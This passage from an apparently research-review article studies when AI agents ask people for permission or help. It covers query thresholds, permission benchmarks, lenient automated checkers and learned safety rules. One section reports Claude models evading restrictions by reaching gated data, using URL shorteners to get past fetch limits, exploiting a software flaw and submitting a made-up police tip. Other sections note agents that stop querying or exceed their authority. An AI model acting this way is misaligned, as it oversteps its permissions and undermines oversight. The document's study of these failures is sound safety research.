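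The simple formula and the optimal rule differ greatly in a simulation with 40 steps, a penalty of 0.002 per step and a 60% initial chance of success. The simple formula sets the first threshold at 0.83, so the agent hands over 62% of tasks after a single step. The optimal threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 for nearly the whole task, because the penalty for another step is tiny and the step may reveal whether the agent is on the right track. The threshold then jumps to 0.75 at the end. The optimal rule hands over 40% of tasks and reaches 96.0% accuracy, compared with 68% and 93.4% for the simple formula.

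When the expert is a person, an interruption is a far greater burden than a few steps of computation. This gives the agent a reason to finish a draft before asking, as long as it can undo the steps.

All of this depends on *b*. Shaikh proves that errors in *b* add at most *L* times their average size to the cost when the agent uses the threshold at which acting and handing over cost the same. The worst errors come from wrong answers that look right. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help in 37% of tasks instead of 47%.

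A small test used real models on 257 programming tasks. The junior model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 62.3% of them, and the senior, with 7 billion, solved 80.9%. Shaikh fitted *b* to the junior's word-by-word uncertainty, using runs whose outcome was known. At the start of an answer, *b* ranked a future success above a future failure about 51% of the time, hardly better than chance. By the end, this had risen to 76%.

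With a fixed threshold, the junior handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. A rule that waited for complete answers generated 43% more text for about the same accuracy. Shaikh reports that early handovers take no more computation than running the junior alone, but this counts words from both models equally. The senior has more than four times as many parameters, so the pair probably uses nearly twice as much computation as the junior alone. The test did not use the optimal-stopping thresholds, so their advantage over a fixed threshold has been shown only in simulation.

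Of the junior's 97 failures, the senior solved only 54. Better judgement about when to ask could not have rescued the other 43.

### Queries that an agent learns to skip

An answer has no value to an agent that can already infer it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) presents a game in which this causes a problem. Each of two agents must pick one of several options with visible values. One option is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which, by incurring a query cost and giving up a small reward of its own. That other agent can then post a warning.

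Here answers come from the game, not an expert, but the game separates two questions about cost. The first experiment tested whether agents respond to the cost of a query. With a query cost of *k*, a self-interested agent should query only if its share of the team's reward is above 0.35 + *k*. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol switched between querying and not querying within 0.013 of this threshold, and Claude Opus 4.8 within 0.030.

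With a scripted partner, Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying reduced its own payoff, although it ranked the payoffs correctly every time. Its written reasons sometimes mentioned keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. But in the full game, where its partner was another model, its query rate fell from 55.6% when queries were free to 5.6% at a cost of 0.15. A single measured query rate is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a slightly different setting.

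In another experiment, the model Muse Spark 1.1 used a method called GEPA to repeatedly rewrite its own prompt to raise its score. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In these games the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so an agent could avoid it without asking.

Malenfant then tested the same prompt on different patterns. Success fell to 12.5% when the visible values no longer indicated which option was unsafe, and to zero when the unsafe option was always the one with the lowest value. CAL also stops asking when it can deduce the answer, but only once every rule in its version space agrees. With the rewritten prompt, the agent relied on one rule that happened to fit the original pattern, and an agent that queries 0.3% of the time will rarely get an answer that contradicts its rule.

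Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, trains on pairs of games that look the same but have different unsafe options, so agents cannot use visible cues to tell which options are unsafe without querying. The resulting prompts kept agents querying under all three patterns in five models.

### Asking for permission

An agent that knows exactly how to delete a file may still need to ask whether the user has authorised the deletion. The probability of a correct prediction does not measure authorisation.

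*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases and code. In one, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder, and the agent is about to move a thumbnail to the Trash. In a matched version, it is about to delete the thumbnail permanently. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, but all three agreed on only 79, so some disagreement with their labels is reasonable.

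Ten models made errors in both directions. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 54.8% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, Claude Opus 4.8 in 40.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 20.2%. All ten also held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where the students would have acted. Making an action irreversible reduced the models' willingness to act by 17 to 63 percentage points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference.

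These figures come from models that judged a proposed action. Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user. Every model asked less often in the tasks than in its judgements. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had agreed with the students most, chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user in only 4.2% of the tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

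The two tests differed in several ways. In the tasks, nobody showed the model a proposed action or mentioned permission, and the model could choose a different action that needed no approval. Pochampally therefore does not claim to know the cause. Still, a company that wants to know how often its agent will ask has to observe the agent doing tasks.

Equivalent wordings of the same question changed how often one model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. But when a written policy determined whether to ask, the three models tested on such cases were right 97% to 100% of the time. As in the fine-tuning result, models seem to apply a stated rule well but have trouble supplying the missing part themselves.

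The agent also has to ask a question that the reply can settle. The reply "Yes, go ahead with that action" led the agent to act 97.5% of the time after a plain request for permission, but only a third of the time after a question about timing.

Agents also ask too few questions on other benchmarks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one in which ten models asked for clarification too rarely, a problem that worsened as conversations went on, and another in which agents made up missing details instead of asking. Pochampally cites AuthorizationBench, where agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and agents that asked first exceeded it less often.

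For coding agents, *CONTRA* (2026) first collects many questions whose answers could change the program, then removes those that the requirements already settle or that do not matter. With the same underlying model, it found more of the necessary questions than the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands, with a better balance between missed and needless questions.

### When the reviewer says yes too easily

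A query only helps if someone examines it. Coding agents commonly ask for the user's approval before certain actions, and some can send the request to a second language model instead. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested these automated checkers in three widely used coding agents. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. In one case, the checker let the agent delete someone else's files, although the user had authority only over their own.

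The threshold rule can take this into account. Let *r* be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer approves. Asking then costs $c+r(1-p)w$ on average, if we ignore correct actions that the reviewer blocks, and it is cheaper than acting only when

$$p<1-\frac{c}{(1-r)\,w}.$$

With the clinic's costs of 10 for a call and 200 for an error, the threshold is 0.95 for a perfect reviewer, 0.89 at *r* = 0.54 and 0.29 at *r* = 0.93. A reviewer as lenient as the last is worth consulting only when the agent is probably wrong. An automated checker costs much less than a doctor, so it may still be worth using, but at *r* = 0.93 it prevents only 7% of the expected harm.

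People may also become more lenient when they get too many requests. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 20 of them are wrong. If it asks about the 50 most doubtful, which include 15 of the wrong ones, an attentive reviewer who catches 90% of errors stops 13 or 14. If it asks about all 1,000, a tired reviewer who catches only 30% stops six, so asking about everything is less safe and also burdens the reviewer more. These numbers are invented, and the real rates will depend on the job.

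A fixed cost *c* per query doesn't capture how each additional request makes the reviewer worse at all the others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that the cost of human review may depend on context. The feeding robot's workload model is a step towards including this effect because it takes recent questions into account.

### Working around a refusal

An agent sometimes doesn't need to ask an expert whether an action is allowed. If a database requires a fee or an access token, the agent can infer that it may not simply take the data, much as it would if an expert had said no.

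Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions instead of stopping. They reached data that required a token or a fee, and they used URL-shortening services to get past limits on the tool that fetched web pages. In other cases they exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one such form was a police department's tip page and that the tip was made up.

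Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. As Rijo points out, the company does not report how many incidents occurred or in what share of runs, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

They do reveal a gap in the tests above. In the two-turn test, the prompt offers escalation as one of two choices, but an agent in the middle of a long task has to notice for itself that a blocked request is a reason to stop. If it treats the block as one more technical problem, even a well-chosen threshold makes no difference, because the agent never applies it.

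Anthropic found most of the cases afterwards, in a review of transcripts that began in July 2026. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch this behaviour.

### Agents that do learn, and false alarms

A few language-model agents carry what they learn into later tasks. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), the agent moves through small grid worlds with hidden dangers. A program warns it after each dangerous step but does not explain what was wrong. After every three episodes, the language model reviews the warnings and rewrites a list of rules in plain English. It keeps only this list for the next round.

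The agent gets warnings without asking for them, so there are no queries to limit. It also has to take a dangerous action before it can learn to avoid it, whereas SABRE never allows dangerous actions. But the agent learns quickly, and by the third round Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically triggered no warnings in any of the five worlds. When the agent saw its rewards but no warnings, rewriting the rules sometimes made it less safe, because it found better ways to exploit the reward.

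Gallego then added false alarms on up to half of all harmless steps. The average safety score fell by only 15%, but the separate scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are less reassuring.

| World | Fixed prompt, no warnings | Accurate warnings | 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box into a corner | 38 | 43 | 35 |
| Disabling an off switch | 38 | 42 | 42 |
| Misbehaving when unsupervised | 17 | 41 | 17 |
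| Racing a boat the wrong way | 20 | 20 | about 20 |
| Picking up a harmful item | −4 | 44 | 44 |

In the first and third worlds, the agent that received false alarms did no better than one that received no warnings. In the boat race the agent behaved safely from the start, and in the last world it could learn from its rewards alone. The off switch is therefore the only clear case in which the agent learned something from very noisy warnings that it would not have learned without them.

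The scores also vary between runs. In the main experiment, which also used accurate warnings, the median for the unsupervised world was 25 instead of 41. In the boat race, the score fell to −10 with a false-alarm rate of 5% but did not fall that far at higher rates. Gallego suggests that the agent takes rare false alarms at face value but starts to look for patterns when they are common. With only three runs per setting, the drop could also be due to chance.

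One rule the agent wrote for itself was to call an action dangerous only if it had triggered a warning in at least two episodes. This gives the agent limited protection against false alarms, which SABRE lacks because a single wrong ruling can permanently remove the true rule. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, a harmless action repeated in three episodes still meets the agent's condition about 10% of the time, and at 50% it does so half the time.

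Gallego's noise only adds warnings. A missed danger would probably do more harm than an extra warning, since the agent would take the silence as evidence that the action was safe.

The robot agent Thea, in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), learns from answers in a simpler way. It can ask its user which of two similar objects to fetch, or whether it may touch something personal, and it stores the answer as a standing preference so it doesn't have to ask again. This again raises the problem of deciding which other cases an answer covers. If a user lets the robot move a coffee mug off their desk, it still has to work out whether that permission extends to the laptop next to it.
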